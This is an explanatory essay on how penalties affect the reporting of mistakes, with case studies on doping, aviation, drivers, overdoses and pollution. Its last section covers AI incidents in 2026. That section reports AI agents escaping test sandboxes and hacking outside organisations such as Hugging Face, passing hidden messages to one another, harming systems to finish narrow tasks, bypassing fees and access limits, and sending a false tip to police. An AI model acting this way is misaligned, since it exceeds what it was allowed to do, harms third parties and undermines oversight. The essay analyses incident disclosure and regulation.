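Some ethicists and doctors think sport should allow doping under medical supervision. In *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (2004), the philosopher Julian Savulescu and two colleagues argued that officials should test athletes' health instead of looking for drugs. The hormone EPO raises the number of red blood cells, which improves endurance but can thicken the blood dangerously. Officials could, for example, set a safe upper limit for red cells and disqualify anyone above it, whether the cause was EPO, altitude training or natural variation. Athletes could then use drugs openly, and companies would have a reason to develop safer ones.

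Bengt Kayser, Alexandre Mauron and Andy Miah argued in *Current anti-doping policy* (2007) that anti-doping had pushed drug use underground and encouraged dangerous habits such as sharing needles. Elite athletes are also a small minority of users, so a policy built around catching them does little for the many amateurs who take drugs without a doctor's advice.

Critics reply that allowing doping would put pressure on athletes who don't want to take drugs. Under a ban, a clean athlete can hope that the authorities will catch some rivals who dope. If drugs were legal, athletes who declined them would be at a disadvantage, and young athletes who wanted to become professionals would face that choice early. It is uncertain how strong the pressure would be. In a 1984 study, about half of elite athletes said they would take a drug that guaranteed success but killed them within five years. When other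 researchers repeated the question in 2013, only 1% of their sample agreed, according to The Conversation.

Doctors also doubt that medical monitoring can make the drugs safe. Baggish, a professor of medicine, told Michigan Public (*The Enhanced Games are Sunday*, 2026) that there is "simply no way" it can. Some harms, such as heart disease, may take years to appear. Athletes would also still have something to hide under a health limit, because they could gain by secretly taking more than their doctor prescribed.

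Whether permitting doping would reduce total harm depends on how much each user's risk fell and how much the number of users rose. If supervision halved the risk, total harm would fall only if the number of users less than doubled. The dispute over the 2011 survey matters because the required cut in risk depends on how many athletes already dope. If 44% of elite athletes do, supervision that cut the risk by more than 56% would reduce total harm even if every athlete started taking drugs. If only 10% do, the cut would have to exceed 90% to have the same effect. Both calculations assume that users would not take larger doses once they could do so openly.

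### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games, an event that allows doping, took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026. Dowling and Thurston describe a contest designed to show off athletes who openly take legal performance-enhancing drugs (*We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, 2026). Its founder, Aron D'Souza, drew on Savulescu's arguments and presented doping as a matter of individual freedom. The company behind the Games listed on the New York Stock Exchange that month at a publicised value of about $1.2 billion, according to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026).

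The event produced one unofficial world record. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that three of the 42 athletes, including the sprinter Fred Kerley, won events after saying they had taken no drugs. Their wins were awkward for a company that sells enhancement, but they don't show whether the drugs were safe.

Four days before the races, Enhanced (2026), the company that organised them, published a summary of what athletes in its clinical trial had taken:

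| Type of drug | Share of athletes |
|---|---|
| Testosterone | 91% |
| Human growth hormone | 79% |
| Stimulants, such as Adderall | 62% |
| Metabolic modulators, such as anastrozole | 50% |
| EPO | 41% |
| Other anabolic steroids | 29% |
| Hormonal support, such as hCG | 5% |

These percentages fit better as shares of the 34 athletes in the trial who used drugs than as shares of all 36, which is how Carveth's *Nine in Ten Enhanced Games Athletes Used Testosterone* treats them. For instance, 27 out of 34 is 79%, while no whole number out of 36 rounds to 79%. The percentages add up to 357%, so the average user took three or four types of drug. Six other competitors were not in the trial. Two of them used no drugs, and the summary doesn't cover what the other four took.

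It is also unclear how long the athletes took the drugs. Enhanced referred to a 12-week trial period, while GearJunkie reported that the conflict in Iran had cut a planned ten weeks in the United Arab Emirates to eight. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, the first participant enrolled on 12 March, less than ten weeks before Enhanced announced that the drug phase was over.

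The company published almost no health data. Guido Pieles, who chairs its medical and scientific commissions, said he was "very pleased" with the athletes' overall health, and the chief executive said the drugs seemed to have helped with recovery and injury prevention. The announcement did not include the number of athletes who had side effects or stopped taking a drug because of them, the two main outcomes the trial is meant to measure. A spokesperson told DW that the results were on a US government website. In May, the trial's registration described its plans and contained no results.

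Even complete results may be hard to interpret. The trial is due to enrol 60 people and compares those who receive drugs from the company with those who take none or use their own. It doesn't assign people to these groups at random, and everyone knows who is taking what. With so few people taking so many combinations of drugs, doctors will struggle to link an illness to a particular one. The Inserm group considered the study unreliable because of its methods and funding, and said it could not judge the effects on the athletes' health without knowing what each had taken.

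Allowing the drugs did lead to more openness about their use. Athletes could discuss what they took, and doctors could monitor them without exposing them to a ban from the event. But Enhanced won't release individual athletes' drug plans, and it calls the trial data "proprietary" and part of its "competitive moat". Medical privacy is a good reason to withhold some details, and researchers often wait until a trial ends before publishing. However, Enhanced sells testosterone and other treatments to the public, so bad results could hurt its business. The trial is due to finish collecting data on its main outcomes in May 2028 and to follow the athletes until March 2033.

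## Laws that made reporting safer for pilots, drivers and drug users

The Enhanced Games removed doping penalties for a few dozen athletes. Governments have changed penalties for much larger groups, so that pilots, drivers, drug users and polluting companies risk less when they report a mistake, stay at the scene of a crash or call for help. Most of these people were already flying, driving or taking drugs and continued afterwards, so the effect of the penalty is easier to isolate than it is after a research ban.

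### Pilots in the United States

In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) credits the crash with prompting the first American reporting system, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in April 1975. That August the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more if an outside body kept them anonymous.

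The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake. NASA deletes names and other identifying details, and sends the reporter a time-stamped receipt. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the violation some other way, it may still make a formal finding, but it won't impose a fine or suspension on someone with a receipt if:

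- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

Reporting a violation to NASA doesn't make the FAA more likely to discover it, and if the FAA does, the pilot can use the receipt from the report to avoid the penalty. In the first section's model, reporting therefore has almost no downside for the pilot, and even a small chance of discovery makes it worthwhile.

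The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports of either, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The system covers near misses and minor breaches, but a pilot who broke a rule on purpose gets no waiver. Under a separate policy, described in *AC 120-66C* (2020), the FAA takes no enforcement action against organisations that detect, disclose and promptly correct their own violations.

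### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark has figures on reporting from before and after a similar law, and from an earlier change that made reporting riskier. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of reports it had received. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen, who worked for the regulator. Accident investigators also stopped giving the regulator extra information.

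According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association described the obstacles to reporting in a prime-time television interview in 2000. Controllers feared punishment if they reported a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Parliament unanimously changed the law, and the new reporting system began in August 2001.

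SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes Danish rules that require pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics to report safety problems or face a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. Employers can still retrain people or take them off duty if a report shows they lack the necessary skills, but not as a punishment.

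The law also made hiding a mistake riskier. If a controller puts two aircraft too close together, the pilots have to report it. Their report can incriminate the controller unless the controller reports it too.

Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the increase probably came from technical faults and minor deviations that they had not had to report before. Reports of losses of separation, a more informative measure, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. If the true number of losses stayed the same, controllers had been reporting no more than 30–38% of them before the law.

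Pilots also reported more. Denmark told a United Nations aviation conference that reports of problems in flight had risen by more than 75% (ICAO, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*, 2003). The increase seems to have lasted, since the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

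The increase in reports can't all be attributed to immunity, because the law also made reporting compulsory and confidential, and the air traffic control company briefed its staff and set up a new department to investigate reports. The fall in 1998 is better evidence about the effect of confidentiality alone, because the main known change was that outsiders could read the reports. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere, with reports rising sharply in systems that became confidential, and falling or almost stopping when court cases threatened to expose the people who had filed them. Flight International gave a Dutch example, the prosecution of three controllers in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

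The best Danish evidence that more reporting made flying safer concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The reports showed that the problem mainly involved leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The early rise may only mean that more pilots were reporting. The later fall is more encouraging, because there was no similar fall in reports overall.

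### Licences for unauthorised immigrants in California

A driver who flees a crash hides who was responsible, but a victim or witness will often report the crash anyway. Researchers can therefore count many hit-and-runs, which they can't do for hidden laboratory accidents.

California has allowed unauthorised immigrants to get driving licences since January 2015. Before then, according to Immigration Policy Lab's *Authorized to Drive*, an unlicensed immigrant who stayed at the scene of an accident risked deportation and could have their car impounded, which could cost more than $1,000 to recover. Denning notes in *Study Suggests that Licensing Unauthorized Immigrants Improves Traffic Safety* that the law prohibits anyone from using the licence as a reason to investigate or detain its holder over immigration status. The state issued about 605,000 of these licences in the first year.

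Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence (2017), in *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety*, used monthly accident records from 2006 to 2015 to see whether hit-and-runs changed more in counties where more immigrants got the new licences. California did not publish the number of new licences for each county, so the researchers estimated it by projecting each county's licence numbers forward from 2011–2014 and attributing any excess in 2015 to the law.

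*Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?* (Duan, 2017) reports that the rate of hit-and-runs fell by 7–10%, or about 4,000 crashes a year. The overall accident rate and the fatal accident rate did not clearly change.

The researchers needed both measures because hit-and-runs can fall for two reasons: drivers may flee less often, or they may crash less often. These invented figures show how the total separates the two:

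| | All crashes | Hit-and-runs | Share of drivers who fled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| After, if drivers flee less | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |
| After, if drivers crash less | 920 | 92 | 10% |

In California, the total number of crashes held steady while hit-and-runs fell, which suggests that drivers who crashed became less likely to flee. But the new licence holders were only about 2% of the state's drivers, so a change in how often they crashed might not show up in the total. *Hit-and-Run or Hit-and-Stay?* (French and Gumus, 2024) puts hit-and-runs at about 12% of the crashes that American police record. If the new licence holders had fled after 12% of their crashes and the only change was that they crashed less, 4,000 fewer hit-and-runs would have meant about 33,000 fewer crashes, a drop that researchers might well have noticed. But unlicensed drivers probably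 flee more often, so the drop could have been smaller and harder to detect.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reviewed the study for the Associated Press, was not convinced that the law had reduced hit-and-runs. "There are too many alternative explanations," he said in CBS News' *Study*. But he agreed that the licences had not made the roads less safe.

A later paper, *Driver's Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance*, applied a similar method to data up to 2017 and found that the new licences were associated with a 4.4% increase in collisions but no increase in deaths. It also cites a 2018 report by the Institute for Social Research, which measured each county's exposure to the law by its share of unauthorised immigrants and found no effect on hit-and-runs. The institute suggested that the 2016 presidential election had made immigrants afraid of the police again, but it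 proposed this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, a safe harbour works only as long as people trust the government to honour it.

The comparison between fleeing and crashing is more reliable for fatal crashes, because the authorities record nearly all of them whether or not the driver stays. Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula (2023), in *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?*, studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in six states with many unauthorised immigrants. Four of the states (California, Illinois, Nevada and New Mexico) had introduced licences for them, while Arizona and Texas had not. The licences reduced the hit-and-run share of deaths by between 20% and more than 50%, depending on the method, and did not significantly change the overall death rate. Because the study covers only six states and its estimates vary widely, the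 direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Stricter drink-driving laws

French and Gumus studied a change that made staying at the scene of a crash riskier. Between 1982 and 2008, every American state adopted a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% for drivers, in most cases replacing a limit of 0.10%. Drivers between the two limits then had a new reason to leave before the police arrived. Adopting the stricter limit was associated with an 8.3% increase in hit-and-run deaths, but not with a similar rise in other traffic deaths.

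This is close to what critics of research bans predict, but it doesn't mean that the stricter limit did more harm than good. The average state had about 853 traffic deaths a year in this period, including 32 from hit-and-runs. An 8.3% increase in hit-and-run deaths would add fewer than three deaths a year. The stricter limit would have saved lives overall if it reduced the other 821 deaths by more than about a third of 1%.

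Some states had also set the penalty for fleeing too low. In Texas the maximum sentence for leaving the scene of a fatal crash was 10 years, half the maximum for killing someone while driving drunk, until the state made the penalties equal in 2013. In 2014 Florida doubled the minimum sentence for a drunk driver who leaves a fatal crash, from two years to four. Both changes raised the penalty for hiding instead of lowering the penalty for reporting. But a drunk driver who flees and sobers up may still avoid the drunk-driving charge, because the police can no longer measure how much alcohol was in the driver's blood.

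### Calling for help at an overdose

Good Samaritan laws protect people from some drug charges when they call for help at an overdose. All 50 American states now have one, according to *Using qualitative system dynamics modeling to understand overdose bystander behavior*, and Canada passed a national law in 2017.

*A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* found that some states protect people who call for help from arrest, while others offer them only a lighter sentence, and that many states exclude people under court supervision. Ohio's law covers minor drug possession, but a person can use it only twice, and people on parole or probation can't use it. Anyone who uses the law may have to get a referral for addiction treatment within 30 days and show proof of it, according to *It's a last straw situation*.

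Most people who use drugs don't call 911 when they witness an overdose, according to research cited in *Overdose responses among rural people who use drugs*. Common reasons are fear of the police and a belief that the person doesn't need an ambulance.

*Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* followed a Pittsburgh programme that hands out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Overall, people called 911 in only 16% of the overdoses they reported to the programme. Calls rose temporarily after Pennsylvania's Good Samaritan law took effect around the start of 2015, but in the final six months of the study, people called in fewer than 6% of cases.

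Naloxone may be part of the explanation. Once a friend is breathing again, an ambulance seems less necessary, although the overdose can return up to 90 minutes later. If so, naloxone made calling for help seem less valuable, while the remaining risk of arrest stayed the same. These figures come from people who already had naloxone, so they may not apply to everyone who witnesses an overdose.

A Good Samaritan law can encourage people to report overdoses only if they know about it. *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance* found that people in Indiana who knew about the law's protections were more likely to have called 911 at the last overdose they saw. The sample was only 75 people, and the result barely reached statistical significance. People who know about the law may also be in closer contact with health services and more willing to call even without the law.

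After training on the Canadian law, 89.6% of people surveyed in British Columbia said they would call emergency services at a future overdose, according to *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events*. That is far higher than the share who actually called in Pittsburgh. The two groups lived under different laws, but people may also find it easier to say they would call than to do it when drugs are present.

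Studies of whether these laws reduce overdose deaths have produced mixed results, and some found no significant effect. A law could still save some lives in a state where total deaths are rising. American opioid deaths rose by 61% between 2019 and 2021 as stronger drugs spread, which could hide a law's effect. But if people rarely call for help, or stop calling after the first few years, the laws are unlikely to reduce deaths by much.

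### Companies that disclose their own pollution

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?* points out that the policy is a formal statement of the agency's approach and not a law. Companies therefore have a weaker guarantee than Danish pilots, whose immunity is in a statute.

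Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. However, in a 2008 version of the paper, they found improvement only at facilities with good records. Abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at those facilities, but not at ones with a history of problems. Companies that were already improving may also have been the most willing to disclose, so the policy may have done more to identify good managers than to improve management.

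Inspectors reduced their scrutiny of companies that disclosed. The 2008 results suggest that this was reasonable for facilities with good records but risky for the others, which could receive less scrutiny without changing much.

It is less clear whether inspections persuade companies to disclose in the first place. Some research finds that companies come forward mainly when they fear being caught, as the reporting model predicts, but other studies have found no link between inspections and use of the policy. Companies have also used the policy more for failures to file required paperwork than for serious emissions, so the discount may be too small to persuade them to report the most important violations.

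### Deterrence and publicity

A lighter penalty could make people less careful. The aviation rules reduce this danger by excluding deliberate violations, and the FAA's five-year condition stops pilots from relying on the waiver repeatedly. The EPA requires companies to fix what they disclose. The later rise in collisions in California gives the objection some support, though the most likely cause is that people with licences drove more.

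There is also good evidence that harsh treatment of violators can improve safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces American workplace safety rules. In 2009 it adopted a policy of issuing press releases to local media and trade publications about violations that led to fines of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used the threshold as a natural experiment. Employers fined slightly below it should resemble those fined slightly above it, except that only those above it get a press release. After a press release, other facilities complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their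 workers.

The estimate could be biased because inspectors record violations only at the places they visit, and a press release could change which places those are. Johnson sets out this problem formally in *Online Appendix*. The American Economic Association noted that the effect may shrink as unions and local newspapers decline.

Johnson's result is compatible with the Danish one. OSHA publicised violations that the government had already found, which gave employers more reason to follow the rules. In Denmark, the publicised information came from people's own reports, and reports fell by half. A regulator could therefore publicise what its inspectors find and keep self-reports confidential. NIH's draft biosafety policy, however, would require institutions to post all their incident reports online.

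### Applying these laws to research

A safe harbour for dangerous research would cover far fewer people. Denmark's 3,700 reports a year were enough to reveal a pattern at one airport, and a single report did not stand out. If only a dozen laboratories do the riskiest virus experiments, deleting the names from a report won't hide who sent it. An outside body like NASA could still keep reports away from the regulator, but it would be hard to tell whether the system was working, because a rise from one report a year to three could easily be chance.

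The worst research accidents are rare but could do enormous harm. Aviation's reporting rules withdraw protection once there has been an accident, which makes sense because a plane crash is almost impossible to hide. But a laboratory infection may be known only to the person who has it. If a research safe harbour copied the aviation rule, it would offer no protection just when an early report could stop an outbreak. The safe harbours proposed for AI companies could have the same problem.

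Overdose laws take the opposite approach and protect callers because someone is already in danger. But they forgive only minor offences. Legislators might refuse to forgive a researcher whose virus had killed people, even if promising forgiveness would have brought an earlier warning.

The aviation rules also exclude deliberate violations, so similar rules would not protect someone who knowingly did banned research. California's law did cover people who had been knowingly breaking the rules, but it worked by making their driving legal, which is more like replacing a ban with licensing than adding a safe harbour to a ban. The overdose laws are closer to a safe harbour, because the drugs remain illegal, and their effect on calls for help looks weaker and less lasting. Drivers and drug users differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be a fair test.

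A pilot who reports a mistake can usually keep flying, while a researcher who reports an accident in banned work may lose the whole programme. In the first section's example, the researcher lost 110 by reporting and an average of 45 by hiding. If 60 of the 110 came from losing the project and 50 from punishment, a safe harbour that cancelled all the punishment would still leave a loss of 60. That is more than 45, so the researcher would still hide the accident. Colleagues would also have reason to keep quiet, because they would lose the same project. Under a rule like Denmark's, each of them would also have to file a report to be safe from punishment. Even with the safe harbour, reporting would be the better choice only if the authorities raised the chance of discovery from 30% to more than 40%, rewarded people for coming forward, or gave up the ban and let the research continue under supervision.

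## AI incidents in 2026 and the duty to report them

Developing advanced AI is legal in the United States and Europe, so a company that reports an incident doesn't reveal forbidden work. How openly companies report incidents now is the baseline for judging whether a ban would lead them to hide more. The record is short, and most of it dates from the summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

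The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Before releasing a model, developers measure how well it can hack by switching off some of its safeguards and giving it exercises in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. They rely on containment, as do scientists who make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

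On 8 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for the answers to the test, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion, stopped it and published a notice on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible.

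A technical report by OpenAI gives the company's side of the timeline. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests. On 20 July, it found evidence that its agents might have caused the breach and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

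OpenAI reported the incident quickly once it knew, but it had little chance of keeping it secret. Hugging Face had already published its notice, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. In the first section's model, the chance of discovery, *p*, was close to 1, and almost anyone would report under those conditions.

The company had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, told its maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

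Most of these events were near misses, and the people who saw them did not hide them. Responders had traced the June activity to messages that agents had left for one another, yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the messages or understand their importance. An outside body that collected near misses, as NASA does for American pilots, might have asked why testing resumed after two days, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised that the events were worth reporting.

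OpenAI disclosed more over the following weeks. On 28 July it said that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report released on 26 August also described agents breaking into OpenAI's own internal systems. Researchers later said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. These may not have been further break-ins, since OpenAI had said in July that its models used various public web services without compromising them, and it did not list them all.

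### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of willingness to report, because nobody outside the company and its contractor is known to have noticed the incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests and began searching their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found that three of its Claude models had each reached the internet and broken into outside systems, affecting three organisations in all. The earliest case dated from April.

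A contractor, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about how it was set up, and it was connected to the internet even though Anthropic had told the models it wasn't. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

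A company that weighed only the penalties might have kept quiet. The victims didn't know about the breaches, but Irregular and some of Anthropic's own employees could have revealed them later, so *p* was higher than that suggests. The penalty for reporting, *r*, may also have looked smaller just after a competitor had admitted something worse. Anthropic pointed out in its post that, unlike the competitor, it had found the breaches itself and its models had gone through an open connection instead of breaking out. Coming forward also had some value, which is part of *b* in the model.

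OpenAI's disclosure therefore brought three more breaches to light at another company. The model in the first section leaves out this benefit because it goes to other companies' victims rather than the company that reports. It is a reason to reward early reports more generously than their contents alone would justify.

In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) corrected this account, reporting two alignment failures as well. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A regulator that relied on the July post would have concluded that better-sealed test environments would solve most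 of the problem.

In August, a wider search of about 481 million records led Anthropic to a fourth breach, which had happened in January. SecurityWeek reported that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget, so apparently nobody was watching closely enough to stop it. The Next Web reported that all four breaches involved tests built by the same outside partner, and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

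Other organisations reported incidents that summer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The lack of similar announcements from other developers could mean that their models stayed contained, that the developers had not searched their records, or that they had searched and said nothing.

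A different kind of lapse at Anthropic lasted for 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the lapse, which the company disclosed in one of its own risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, which presumably makes it harder to learn whether anyone misused the models. Without logs, a company could report an accident as a near miss without knowing it.

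### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on less serious incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Claude had exploited basic coding flaws, submitted forms it should not have, avoided requirements for fees or access tokens, and used shortened web addresses to get around other limits. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says Anthropic briefed the White House on the government cases and notified each agency.

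One of them was the Philadelphia Police Department. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It submitted a message suggesting it might know something about a case. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the site's filter marked the message as spam, so investigators never saw it. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

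Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A rule requiring companies to notify victims within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay only from 81 days to 73.

| Incident | When it happened | Company found it | Company told victims | Company told public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
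| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The time between discovery and notice grew from less than a day to nine days, but three cases are too few to call this a trend. The false tip was also the least urgent of the three. The police had to do little more than check a spam folder, whereas Hugging Face needed to know immediately which of its passwords the agents had.

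Anthropic did not name most of the organisations in its October report. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says that some of them had asked not to be named. Victims of a breach may have their own reasons for secrecy, such as fear of attracting other attackers, so not all secrecy about an incident comes from the company that caused it.

### What the laws require

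The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
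- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If the code applied to the breaches that Anthropic found on 24 July, Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report them to the AI Office.

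California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a much higher threshold for reporting. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts only if someone is killed or injured. As far as is known, the summer's breaches injured nobody, so these provisions probably did not require a report.

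Even when no one is injured, SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring it out. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion covers the OpenAI case, in which the test was meant to bring out hacking but not an escape. SB 53 doesn't otherwise exempt internal testing, and large developers must also summarise for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

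New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027 and has the shortest general deadline of the three.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
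| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't obtain them the way the Sunshine Project obtained Texas A&M's e-mails. SB 53 also forbids companies to punish employees who work on catastrophic risks for warning the authorities about those risks, and it requires large developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous warnings. The EU's general whistleblower rules cover violations of the AI Act.

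None of the three laws promises a lower penalty to a company that reports its own incident. The American fines are also small for companies of this size. If a report could delay a developer's product or lead to a lost contract, a $1 million fine for staying silent adds little to *f*, the penalty for hiding.

The Next Web points out that every reporting duty begins when a company knows about an incident, and that Anthropic's search shows finding out can take a lot of resources. A developer that keeps few records, or doesn't search the ones it has, may never have anything to report. Its position is similar to that of the virologist in the section on gain-of-function research who skips a test for fear of the result.

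### Investigations after the disclosures

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, on 23 July, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the Hugging Face breach as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and officials in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. After Anthropic's October report, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems.

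The European inquiry has gone further. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over the breaches. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said in Dublin on 14 October that such requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

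In December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

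The AI Act may not cover the breaches, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argued in October that this exemption covers the companies' tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which normally means planned trials outside the laboratory. It is unclear whether a sealed test becomes a real-world test when the model gets out.

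The outcome affects reporting as well as the fines. If the exemption covers these tests, companies may have no European duty to report accidents at the stage when they run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. If it doesn't, they must report, but an honest report could lead to a case against them.

### Do investigations discourage disclosure?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the investigations have made AI companies more or less open. There are too few companies and incidents to learn much from an ordinary statistical comparison.

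The first section's model implies that investigations discourage disclosure. Anthropic found breaches that the victims had missed, told them within days and published an account. It may now face a formal investigation alongside OpenAI, whose breach the victim discovered first. A company that finds something similar next year could reasonably conclude that coming forward brings no advantage. Its lawyers may advise it to publish less detail, since OpenAI's list of missed warnings is the sort of evidence a prosecutor would look for. Investigations could also discourage companies from looking for breaches, since a company that doesn't look has nothing to disclose or hide.

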